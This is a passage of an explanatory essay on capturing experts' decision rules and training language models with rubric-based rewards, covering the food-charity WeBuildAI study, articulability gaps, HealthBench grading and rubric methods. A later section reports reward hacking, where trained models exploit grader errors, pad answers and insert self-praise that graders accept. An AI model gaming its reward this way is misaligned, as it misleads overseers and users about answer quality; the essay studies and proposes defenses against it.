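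An expert doesn't have to classify every case if the classes have an order and each finding can only make a patient more urgent. If a patient with just low oxygen and breathlessness is urgent, so is anyone with those two findings, with or without others, so one answer classifies four patients. If a patient with just low oxygen and chest pain isn't urgent, neither is anyone with only one of those findings or with no findings. For the doctor's full rule, six answers are enough to classify all 16 patients, two about pairs of findings that are urgent and four about pairs that aren't. An analyst who doesn't know the rule will usually need a few more, because he can't tell in advance which six to ask about.

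The same logic also reveals mistakes. If the doctor later marks a patient with low oxygen, breathlessness and chest pain as not urgent, one of her two answers must be wrong, and the program can ask her which. *An approach to ordinal classification problems* (1994) describes ORCLASS, a system that checks a decision-maker's answers for consistency and lets her correct the resulting rules. She answers using verbal scales and descriptions of the classes, so she doesn't need any weights.

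Derived rules still depend on the analyst's assumptions. An old ECG abnormality or a chronic lung disease makes another finding less alarming, so a simplifying assumption that ignores this fails for those patients unless somebody mentions the exceptions. A rule derived from a doctor's answers also describes how she judged invented patients, and she may not endorse it when she sees it written down, so it makes sense to show her the rule and ask whether she agrees.

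### Choosing and scoring at a food charity

In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), the same people expressed their policy in two formats and then compared the results. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes leftover food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher picks the recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients because a dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day.

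The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, its donors, its volunteers and the organisations that receive food. Each was to end up with a personal model of who should get a donation. The models used up to eight facts:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of people the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the median income there
- the poverty rate there
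- the time since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

In the first session, participants made 40 to 50 choices, each between two invented recipients. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model with a linear utility to each person's choices, and it predicted better than the neural networks and decision trees they also tried. They left improbable combinations, such as a very high income with very high poverty, out of the choices, so the weights for income and poverty may be hard to separate.

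In the second session, participants made a scoring table by hand. They decided how many points a recipient should get for each level of each fact, tried the table on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. The table is a list of direct weights, though Lee and colleagues call it an explicit rule. Nobody wrote a guideline in prose. The table can include steps and thresholds for a single fact, but it can't make one fact matter only in combination with another. The researchers had experimented with handmade decision trees, which can express such conditions, but the trees soon became too convoluted.

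Fifteen participants completed both sessions and a third in which they compared their two models. Before the third session, they answered 50 new pairs as a test. The researchers labelled the models X and Y, drew both as graphs, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participants learned which model was which only after choosing the one that represented them better.

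Fourteen people answered the test pairs. On average, the model trained on a person's choices predicted 83 per cent of the answers and the scoring table 78 per cent, a difference of two to three pairs out of 50. The choice model did better for ten people and the scoring table for three, with one tie. The gap was much larger for some individuals. The choice model predicted 92 per cent of one staff member's answers and her table 68 per cent, while for one volunteer the figures were 56 and 80 per cent. The researchers noticed that the choice models did badly for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

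Ten of the 15 participants chose the model trained on their choices, and five chose their scoring table. All but one cared most about how closely the model matched their beliefs. Four of the five who kept their tables thought the tables balanced the facts better and screened out unimportant ones. The models trained on their choices had learned things they disagreed with, such as giving a recipient more and more credit the larger it was.

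The fifth was R2, who runs a shelter and food pantry. His choice model predicted 90 per cent of his test answers and his table only 76 per cent, but he kept the table. He didn't trust his own choices or a model built from them. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he wanted to write a rule and accept its consequences. The table's lower score isn't evidence that it was wrong, since he had rejected the answers used to test it.

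By contrast, F3, who worked for the charity and made such decisions herself, thought of real deliveries when she chose between two recipients, and paid attention to practical matters like travel time. When she filled in the scoring table, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She liked that the table pushed her beyond day-to-day thinking, but she picked the choice model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. The two models correctly predicted 92 and 86 per cent of her test answers.

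The two tasks felt different to other participants too. Many found choosing emotional because it reminded them of real organisations, while one called the scoring "robotic". Lee and colleagues suspect that scoring brings out people's ideals and that choosing makes them think of constraints and feelings. If so, the format changed the policy itself as well as how accurately people reported it.

The comparison favoured the choice models in two ways. The test used pairwise choices, the format those models had learned from. Thirteen participants had also answered another 50 to 100 pairs after making their tables, so for many the choice model was the more recent of the two. One of them had been inconsistent about the size of the recipient in the first session, decided while making the table that size shouldn't matter, and then used the new pairs to test that decision. A choice model retrained on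 such answers already includes the benefit of having stated a rule. Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which kind of model is more accurate, which is reasonable with only 14 participants.

All the participants knew some part of the service, but most weren't experts in allocating donations. The study therefore shows more about what happens when people have to express one policy in two formats than about how well specialists know their rules.

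### What written criteria miss

In a larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's preferences anybody could put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts and records of how people had judged them in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories won awards and which jokes got the most votes, and didn't collect new ratings.

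Researchers built three models for each of 42 prediction tasks. The first used only computer programs that check something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether every step in a proof follows from the one before, and a language model scored each text against them. The third, called the full model, was trained on the texts themselves along with people's decisions, and could also use the criteria scores. The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the second and third models. It measures how much of a shared preference a model can learn from examples but not from written criteria.

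They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn text that people chose above one they didn't. A coin toss gets 0.5. The share of the preference that the criteria capture is then

articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write fiction from a given idea, the AUC was 0.665 with criteria and 0.792 for the full model. The AUC with criteria was therefore 0.165 above the chance level of 0.5, which is 57 per cent of the full model's 0.292, leaving a gap of 43 per cent.

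Such a gap could mean that the researchers hadn't found enough criteria. They searched for more with four automatic methods, partly by showing a language model texts with their labels and asking what might explain the difference. They then estimated how much the undiscovered criteria would add, using a technique that ecologists use to count animals. If G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new, the undiscovered criteria are worth about G × μ/(1 − μ). For example, if the last round raised the AUC by 0.01 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the rest would add about 0.0025. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. On the story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that further criteria would not raise it past 0.668.

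They also had to make sure that the full model hadn't learned something irrelevant, such as the time of day when somebody posted a story. Removing such features lowered its AUC on the story votes by 0.05. After all their corrections, they put the gap for this task at 34 to 43 per cent. Better-worded criteria, better judges and other ways of combining the scores didn't close the gaps. However, they trained the full model with and without the criteria scores and reported the better result, which could widen the gaps slightly.

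Across each field as a whole, criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and the criteria missed 8 to 26 per cent of the preference in mathematics tasks and 8 to 28 per cent in coding tasks. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of the preference in votes for jokes on one forum, more than the researchers had expected. In mathematics, automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which answer a questioner would accept (an AUC of 0.55 at best), while written criteria such as having no jumps in the argument did better, at about 0.65.

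Two people then read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly but the criteria model did not. Many were clearly written or had a twist, and some were novel compared with the other texts. The readers could therefore name at least part of what the criteria had missed. But they often struggled to describe a quality like novelty in more detail, and a language model that scores one text at a time may be unable to detect it.

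### Experts and crowds

Selections by experts, such as prizes and editors' picks, were the easiest to capture in words, and community votes were the hardest. Criteria accounted for all of the predictable preference in expert lists of the best stories, compared with 57 per cent for the crowd's votes. The difference was much smaller in academic research, where criteria accounted for 64 per cent for paper prizes, 61 per cent for conference acceptance and 58 per cent for citations.

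Spangher and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of "collective tacit knowledge", meaning norms that a group shares but that change too often for anyone to write down. The gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), as this idea would predict. But a simpler explanation also fits. Editors and juries often have published criteria and have to defend their picks to one another, which encourages choices they can justify. Voters in a crowd never have to agree on a reason, so their total may combine several different preferences, even if each voter could have explained their own.

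The result is fairly encouraging for someone building a decision model with a few specialists. A large reservation is that none of the 42 tasks resembles medical triage or child protection, where missing a case can do far more harm than an editor missing a good story when picking the best ones.

### What the gap costs

An articulability gap matters in practice if the full model and the criteria model would pick different things. For 16 tasks, Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had chosen, such as the answers to one question, and measured how often each model's top pick was among the texts that people chose. They call the difference between the two rates selection regret. The table gives their figures for five tasks. The last column compares the full model's rate with the criteria model's, using only the groups in which they picked different texts.

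| Task | Selection regret | Full model right : criteria model right |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers: citations | 0.171 | 4.4 : 1 |
| Research papers: acceptance | 0.109 | 2.1 : 1 |
| Mathematics: accepted answers | 0.067 | 1.4 : 1 |
| Research papers: selected for a talk or spotlight | 0.065 | 1.3 : 1 |
| Stories: votes | 0.061 | 1.5 : 1 |

A regret of 0.171 means that the full model's pick matched people's choice in about 17 more groups out of every 100. Regret was positive in 13 of the 16 tasks. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small regret, because regret depends on how close the candidates are to each other. On the mathematics site, for example, accepted answers had a smaller gap than votes but a larger regret.

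The researchers also had both models rank pools of machine-written stories, with some human ones mixed in. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked first a scene with plenty of dialogue that got full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with the opposite scores. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22. Across the tasks they tested, the full model's top choice ranked higher with the criteria model than the criteria model's top choice did with the full model. This suggests that choosing by criteria loses more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model loses on the criteria. But the researchers didn't ask human readers which stories they liked, so both models could be wrong.

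This study can't show how well experts know their own rules, because nobody asked the editors, reviewers or voters for their reasons. Language models proposed many of the criteria, and others came from a human-written collection that included professional guidance and community rules. The gap therefore measures what these criteria can convey to a language model acting as judge. An expert's own account might include something the search missed, but it might also leave out more if she has never noticed many of the 144 factors that help predict her taste.

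The researchers also don't claim that the gaps consist of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but can't put into words. They have ruled out several other explanations, but that doesn't show what the gaps consist of.

### When the rule and the decisions disagree

Suppose the clinic's records show that the referral doctor often refers patients with a worrying ECG but no chest pain, although her rule requires both. The rule may misdescribe how she decides, because she knows that some people, especially those with diabetes, have heart attacks without pain, and she has acted on this for years without thinking to mention it. If so, the builder should change the rule to match her decisions.

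Alternatively, the written rule may be better than her decisions. An alarming trace may make her nervous at the end of a long clinic, and if she reviewed the same patients a week later, she would say that most of them could have waited. In that case the builder should follow the written rule and treat the decisions as mistakes, but the records alone are not enough to tell which possibility is true.

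F3's preference for her choice model fits the first reading. Her scoring table described what she aspired to, and when she saw the two side by side, she said that the choices reflected what mattered in practice. This reading doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. *Beyond Candor*, an article about courtroom judges, distinguishes candor, which means never knowingly giving a false reason, from introspection, which means examining one's own mind for errors. A candid judge can still be wrong about why she ruled as she did. The article suggests that this might be acceptable for judges, but it isn't for a doctor who writes a guideline, because a model will apply her stated reasons to patients she never sees.

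The participant who decided that the size of an organisation shouldn't matter illustrates the second reading. The participant's early choices had favoured small recipients in some pairs and large ones in others, and stating a rule exposed this inconsistency. The charity's records also fit this reading. A fifth of the recipients had been getting 70 per cent of the donations, although no policy called for this. Dispatchers tended to pick recipients that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues had all 23 personal models vote on 1,760 past donations. The recipients the models picked were in poorer neighbourhoods (a median poverty rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3), and the median trip was slightly shorter (5.5 miles, compared with 6.15). A model trained on the dispatchers' past decisions would have learned their habits instead.

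That result is better evidence for careful thought than for written rules, because 18 of the 23 models came from pairwise choices. The participants had made those choices away from the telephone, with the relevant facts in front of them.

Dawes made a related argument before his work on equal weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he notes that a linear formula fitted to a judge's own predictions can forecast the outcome better than the judge can, so many of the judge's departures from the formula must be noise. This is evidence for applying a rule consistently, but not for any particular stated rule, because formulas with random weights also beat the judges. Where outcomes are known, a model builder can check whether the stated rule or the judge's decisions predict them better.

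Both readings assume that the expert has a definite policy, which her words or decisions can misrepresent. The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted this. He pointed to a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers to questions that ought to be equivalent, and he thought people construct their preferences partly in response to the question. F3 may have had no settled view about poverty and travel time until she was asked, and then formed a different one for each format. In that case neither model misdescribes her, and someone still has to decide which one the charity should use.

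The third session at 412 Food Rescue shows how to find out which reading applies in a given case. The researchers showed people the pairs on which the two models disagreed, without saying which model was which, instead of asking whether they trusted their rule in general. At the clinic, an analyst could select the patients with a frightening ECG and no chest pain, hide the doctor's original decisions, and ask her to decide again. He should do this more than once, since people change their minds about close cases. If she still wants to see these patients the same day, the guideline needs a clause about patients without pain. If she would now let them wait, the builder should correct their labels before training on them.

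## Training language models on written criteria

Once the doctor endorses a rule, the builder has to incorporate it into a model. A language model can be trained on the rule in three ways, which differ in who or what reads its text during training.

Labellers can read the guideline and apply it to a few thousand referral letters. The model trains on the letters and their labels, so it has to learn the guideline's conditions from these examples.

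One way to train a language model on written criteria is to give them to a grader as a rubric. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader checks each one against the rubric and turns the results into a score, called the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric replaces a reward model fitted to people's choices. The model in training normally doesn't see the rubric.

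The third option is to have the model read the guideline directly. The builder puts the guideline in the input, has the model reason through many letters, and keeps the examples that a grader approves. He then trains the model on those examples without the guideline in the input. The aim is for the model to recall the right clause when a new letter arrives and work out what follows from it. In Roberts's test, by contrast, the instructions stayed in the input and nobody trained the models on them.

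### From a few rules to a rubric for every question

DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it presented in 2022, such as not pretending to be human. Labellers tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then said whether it had. A model trained on these labels estimated how likely an answer was to break a rule, and this estimate became part of Sparrow's reward.

Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model for much of this work. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. It also used the principles to pick the better of two answers, and these choices were used to train a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace the use of written criteria as rewards back to this method,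 which used the same principles for every task.

For its rule-based rewards (2024), OpenAI split good behaviour into short statements that a grader could check, such as whether a refusal includes an apology or judges the user. It fitted a weight to each statement and added the weighted total to the score from an ordinary reward model. For deliberative alignment, at the end of the same year, OpenAI gave a model the safety policy and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. A grader filtered the results, and OpenAI then trained the model on those that passed, with the policy removed from the input. A further round of training used a grader that could read the policy.

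These methods dealt mostly with safety, where one set of rules covers many requests. The criteria for a good medical answer vary from question to question, so from 2025 researchers increasingly gave each question its own rubric. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), such rubrics are useful even where a program can check the final answer, because that check does not assess the reasoning behind it.

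### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A "pitfall", which an answer earns credit for avoiding, gets 0.9.

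Suppose a user writes that her home oximeter shows an oxygen saturation of 90 per cent and that she is breathless in bed. The table applies an invented rubric to four possible answers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency help now (essential) | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Asks whether she has chronic lung disease (important) | 0.7 | no | yes | no | no |
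| Mentions that cold fingers can cause a false reading (optional) | 0.3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Avoids saying that she can safely wait until tomorrow (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

The weights add up to 2.9, and answer A scores 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2, so its reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, a method that compares answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The four answers' rewards average 0.59, so A gets 0.97, B and C get 0.36 each, and D gets −1.68. Training then makes A more likely and D less likely. It also makes B a little more likely, although B never tells a woman who may be in danger to get help.

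The points in a rubric are direct weights, and the reward is an additive model. Because each criterion is either met or unmet, the problem with ranges doesn't arise, but meeting some criteria can still make up for missing others. Asking about lung disease and mentioning cold fingers are together worth as much as the emergency advice, so an answer can make up for leaving out the advice even if the rubric labels it essential. For every answer with the advice to beat every answer without it, its weight would have to exceed 1.9, the total of the other three. The builder could also use a gate, which rejects any answer that fails a requirement. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, allow gates for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

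A rubric can preserve the AND in the doctor's referral rule by putting both conditions into a single criterion. But the usual advice is that each criterion should check one thing, and Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) required this of their annotators in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Splitting the AND into two criteria brings back the problem that no weights can express the policy.

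Rezaei and colleagues also give faults negative weights and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a harmful answer can score below zero. With GRPO, this has the same effect as rewarding an answer for avoiding faults, even though it looks harsher. The two scores for a given question differ only in their zero point and scale, and GRPO removes both.

### Scores give preferences, but not the reverse

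Anyone with the rubric scores can work out that answer A beats C and that B ties with C, but no one can recover the scores from those preferences. With four yes-or-no criteria, one answer can have 16 patterns of results and a pair of answers can have 256. The first answer scores higher in 118 of them. Knowing only that the first answer won therefore rules out just over half of the possibilities, and doesn't show whether either answer mentioned emergency help.

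A grader can choose the right answer while getting some of the criteria wrong, and a record of its choices wouldn't reveal the mistakes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data. The researchers checked by hand how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had graded 100 answers on six criteria each. They agreed with 90.9 per cent of its verdicts, weighted by importance, and with which answer its grades favoured in 48 of 50 pairs.

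### Can a grader apply doctors' criteria?

The best-known test is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations about health, and 34 further criteria apply across many conversations. Physicians also graded answers on those 34 criteria to find out whether a model can grade as doctors do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion.

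The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77 per cent of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 and got 0.707.

That is far from perfect, but the physicians also disagreed with each other in 22.5 per cent of cases, most of which had two graders. Given how often they chose "met", that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, well below the 0.6 that Boudoua and colleagues call acceptable. The disagreement rate was 25.8 per cent in conversations about emergency referrals. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, 90 physicians and then another 45 graded the same 5,750 answers. The two groups' disagreements often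 involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to the emergency department or a limit on a drug.

A good grader can agree with physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with each other. This is more reassuring about the graders than about the criteria, because a model can't learn a doctor's standard precisely from a criterion that two doctors read differently.

### Do rubrics train better models?

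Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler rewards. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In every version, a judge model gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, but what else the judge could read varied.

| What the judge read besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
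| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from having a good answer to compare against. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. A rubric based on the reference answer added about four points, a real but smaller gain.

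HealthBench also favoured rubrics, because it scores answers with them. A multiple-choice science exam is a fairer test, and there the best rubric version beat the plain rating by up to 7 per cent in relative terms. Using the same list of general criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

None of the rubric versions in the table used the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues tried it in their main experiments, but got their best results overall when the judge read the rubric and gave one rating. They consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. With a single rating, a builder can't calculate how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

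### Who writes the rubric

Physicians' time is expensive, so language models write most training rubrics. In the table, a machine-written rubric did as well as the physicians' own. Rezaei and colleagues, however, found that human-written rubrics beat machine-written ones on seven of nine measures.

The gap is much wider on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen because superficial features mislead judges. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same judge pick the better answer in each pair under three conditions. It was right 55.2 per cent of the time without a rubric, 59.0 per cent with one it had written itself, and 83.1 per cent with a human-written one. The judge could evidently apply good criteria but not come up with them. Sun and colleagues think this is because models write general criteria that both answers meet, such as clarity and completeness, while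 people more often name what separates two close answers, such as a missing safety warning.

These results are compatible. Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote its best rubrics from reference answers, which supplied expert knowledge that a judge given only the question lacks.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), two small models judged pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more polished style. The same models generated five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. The table shows how often the judges picked the better answer on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

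| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The size of this effect is partly a result of the experiment's design, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one. But the experiment shows that a judge will follow a misleading criterion even when it would have chosen correctly without one. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a judge to first label each rubric as helpful or misleading, then ignore the misleading ones. On the full benchmark, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 81.3 to 87.8 per cent, though Tulu3-8B gained less than one percentage point.

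Machine-written rubrics also contain redundant criteria. When Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, removed up to three criteria at random from the rubrics used to train a judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points. Redundancy does little harm to a judge that gives one overall verdict, but in a weighted sum, two criteria that check the same thing double its weight without anyone intending it.

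### Combining choices and criteria

Experts can choose between two answers faster than they can write a rubric, but a rubric gives the model more information. Several recent methods are designed to provide both benefits.

Sun and colleagues mine the criteria from preferences. They start with about 36,600 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had marked the better one. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would tell the two answers apart, and the useful ones go into a shared bank. A judge then compares the answers on each criterion i and gives a verdict zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, where a positive number favours the first answer. The total is

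F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + αₘwₘzₘ

The weight wᵢ is the same for every question, while αᵢ depends on the question and is zero for criteria that don't apply to it. A computer fits both by minimising log(1 + e^−F), the loss used to train a Bradley–Terry reward model, over the pairs, with the preferred answer first. New criteria for the next round come from pairs that the current criteria still rank wrongly, or rank correctly by only a small margin.

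This raised the judge's accuracy on RubricBench to 82.8 per cent, almost equal to the 83.1 per cent achieved with human rubrics. On safety questions, though, its accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent with human rubrics. Rare, high-stakes cases may appear too seldom in ordinary preference data for the method to find them, but an expert can write a criterion for such a case before seeing one.

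*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' choices to train a model that writes rubrics. Sixteen experts compared pairs of long research reports on more than 5,000 questions, with at least three experts per pair. The researchers kept pairs in which both reports were good, because the model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. The model gains a point when its rubric scores the preferred report higher and loses one when it doesn't. Once trained, it can write rubrics for new questions without further work from the experts.

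Jia and colleagues put the standard in an editable guideline for writing rubrics rather than training the judge. For each pair of answers, the judge uses the guideline to write criteria based on how the answers differ, then compares the answers on each criterion. When the judge gets a case wrong, an expert can edit the guideline instead of collecting new data.

In a simpler combination, the expert chooses an answer and adds a short reason, such as "B never tells her to get help". The model trains on the choice, and the reason stays on record. If the finished model favors long answers, an auditor can check whether the experts ever gave length as a reason. Such notes would have distinguished between the 14 people in Keswani and colleagues' study who chose the same kidney patient for different reasons.

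*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does something close to this with pictures. For each pair, a model writes an explanation of why people preferred one picture, and a second step checks whether a judge that reads the explanation makes the same choice. The method revises explanations that fail and discards them if they keep failing. But passing the check doesn't show that an explanation gives the real reason for the choice, because "A tells her to get help" and "A is shorter than B" might both lead a judge to the right answer. The explanations also come from the model rather than from the people who chose. An expert's own note can misdescribe her policy too, but at least she wrote it with both answers in front of her.

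### When the grader misreads a criterion

Occasional grading errors become more frequent during training, even if they affect good and bad answers alike at first. A wrongly awarded point raises the reward as much as an earned one, so the model moves towards answers that the grader scores too highly.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often graders gave a model credit that a panel of three leading models rejected. They trained the same small model on medical and science questions with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent. At regular intervals during training, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly gained credits all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to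 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

Graders made more than 53,000 errors. The most common, a third of the total, was giving credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, even though the grading instructions said that every part had to hold. Graders also credited claims that the answer never made, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but lacked the specific point. So a doctor who combines two conditions in one criterion is relying on graders to do what they most often get wrong. She could add a few worked examples to the criterion, including a patient who has low oxygen without breathlessness.

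For some tasks, Xie and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative to using a more capable grading model. They trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the internal activations of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, instead of relying on the text the model writes. This raised agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts from a macro-F1 of 0.44 to 0.84. Using the classifier's output as the reward also produced a better model than using written verdicts from a grader nearly five times as large, and grading took about a tenth of the time.

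Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to act on the criteria. With the cheap grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's own scores kept rising.

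A third check, used in *MetaRubric* (2026), tests the grader directly by deleting the passage that earned a credit and grading the answer again. Sometimes the answer still earns the credit, which shows that the grader wasn't relying on that passage.

### Following the letter of a rubric

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a rubric that awards nine points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility still gets all nine points.

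In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

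Their explanation is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it can go wrong. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight was on including something and 8.6 per cent on avoiding something or being correct. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physicians spread the weight more evenly, but still put 76.1 per cent of it on inclusion.

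This is the most serious of the objections, although the evidence has limits. All the judges were models, each setting had one training run, and the researchers accept that they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest testing this by changing the weights or adding criteria about faults.

Other methods change the rubric or the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. Both methods still need a comparison that doesn't use the rubric. A clinic could do this with little effort by showing its doctors 50 pairs of answers from before and after training and asking only which answer in each pair they would rather send to a patient.

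### Criteria that go out of date

Criteria written before training describe the faults the model has at that point, but new ones can appear later. Rezaei and colleagues mention self-praise, in which a model begins its answer by saying that its advice is the most relevant, and the grader accepts the claim. Someone writing criteria in advance would be unlikely to anticipate this.

OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, it compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per question. Many of the additions concerned evidence or practicality, and some penalised padding. The researchers prove that the total weight of the missing criteria sets an upper limit on the error in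 the direction of training, so one important omission can do as much damage as many small ones.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. On this benchmark, a model trained only on human-written rubrics won 46.4 per cent of the time, and the best version with added criteria won 55.0 per cent. The improvement was about four points on a similar benchmark and about two on a science exam.

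Longer answers account for part of the AlpacaEval result. Before this training, the model won 30.0 per cent of the time, or 28.2 per cent after correcting for length. Training on the human-written rubrics raised the uncorrected win rate by more than 16 points, but left the corrected rate at 28.0 per cent. With the added criteria, the corrected rate reached 31.5 per cent at best. The additions therefore improved the answers, but by much less than the headline gain of more than eight points.

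OnlineRubrics updates the criteria by having a language model write additions and set their weights, without an expert's approval. If the doctor wrote ten criteria for the question about the oximeter, the finished model may have trained on 18, and the eight she never saw may outweigh hers. A builder who stores every version of the rubric can show her the additions and remove the ones she rejects before the next round of training. *MetaRubric* also revises its criteria, but is designed to keep the requirements of the original rubric.

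## Testing whether a model learned the experts' reasons

A clinic that has trained a model on the doctor's rule will usually test it on referrals kept out of training. A high score means that the model mostly reaches her decisions, but it may do so without using her conditions, because something simpler can give the same answers in ordinary cases. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, showed how well a network can match the decisions a rule gives without relying on the rule's conditions. He trained networks on an invented rule, so he knew exactly what they should have learned.

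### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
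6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

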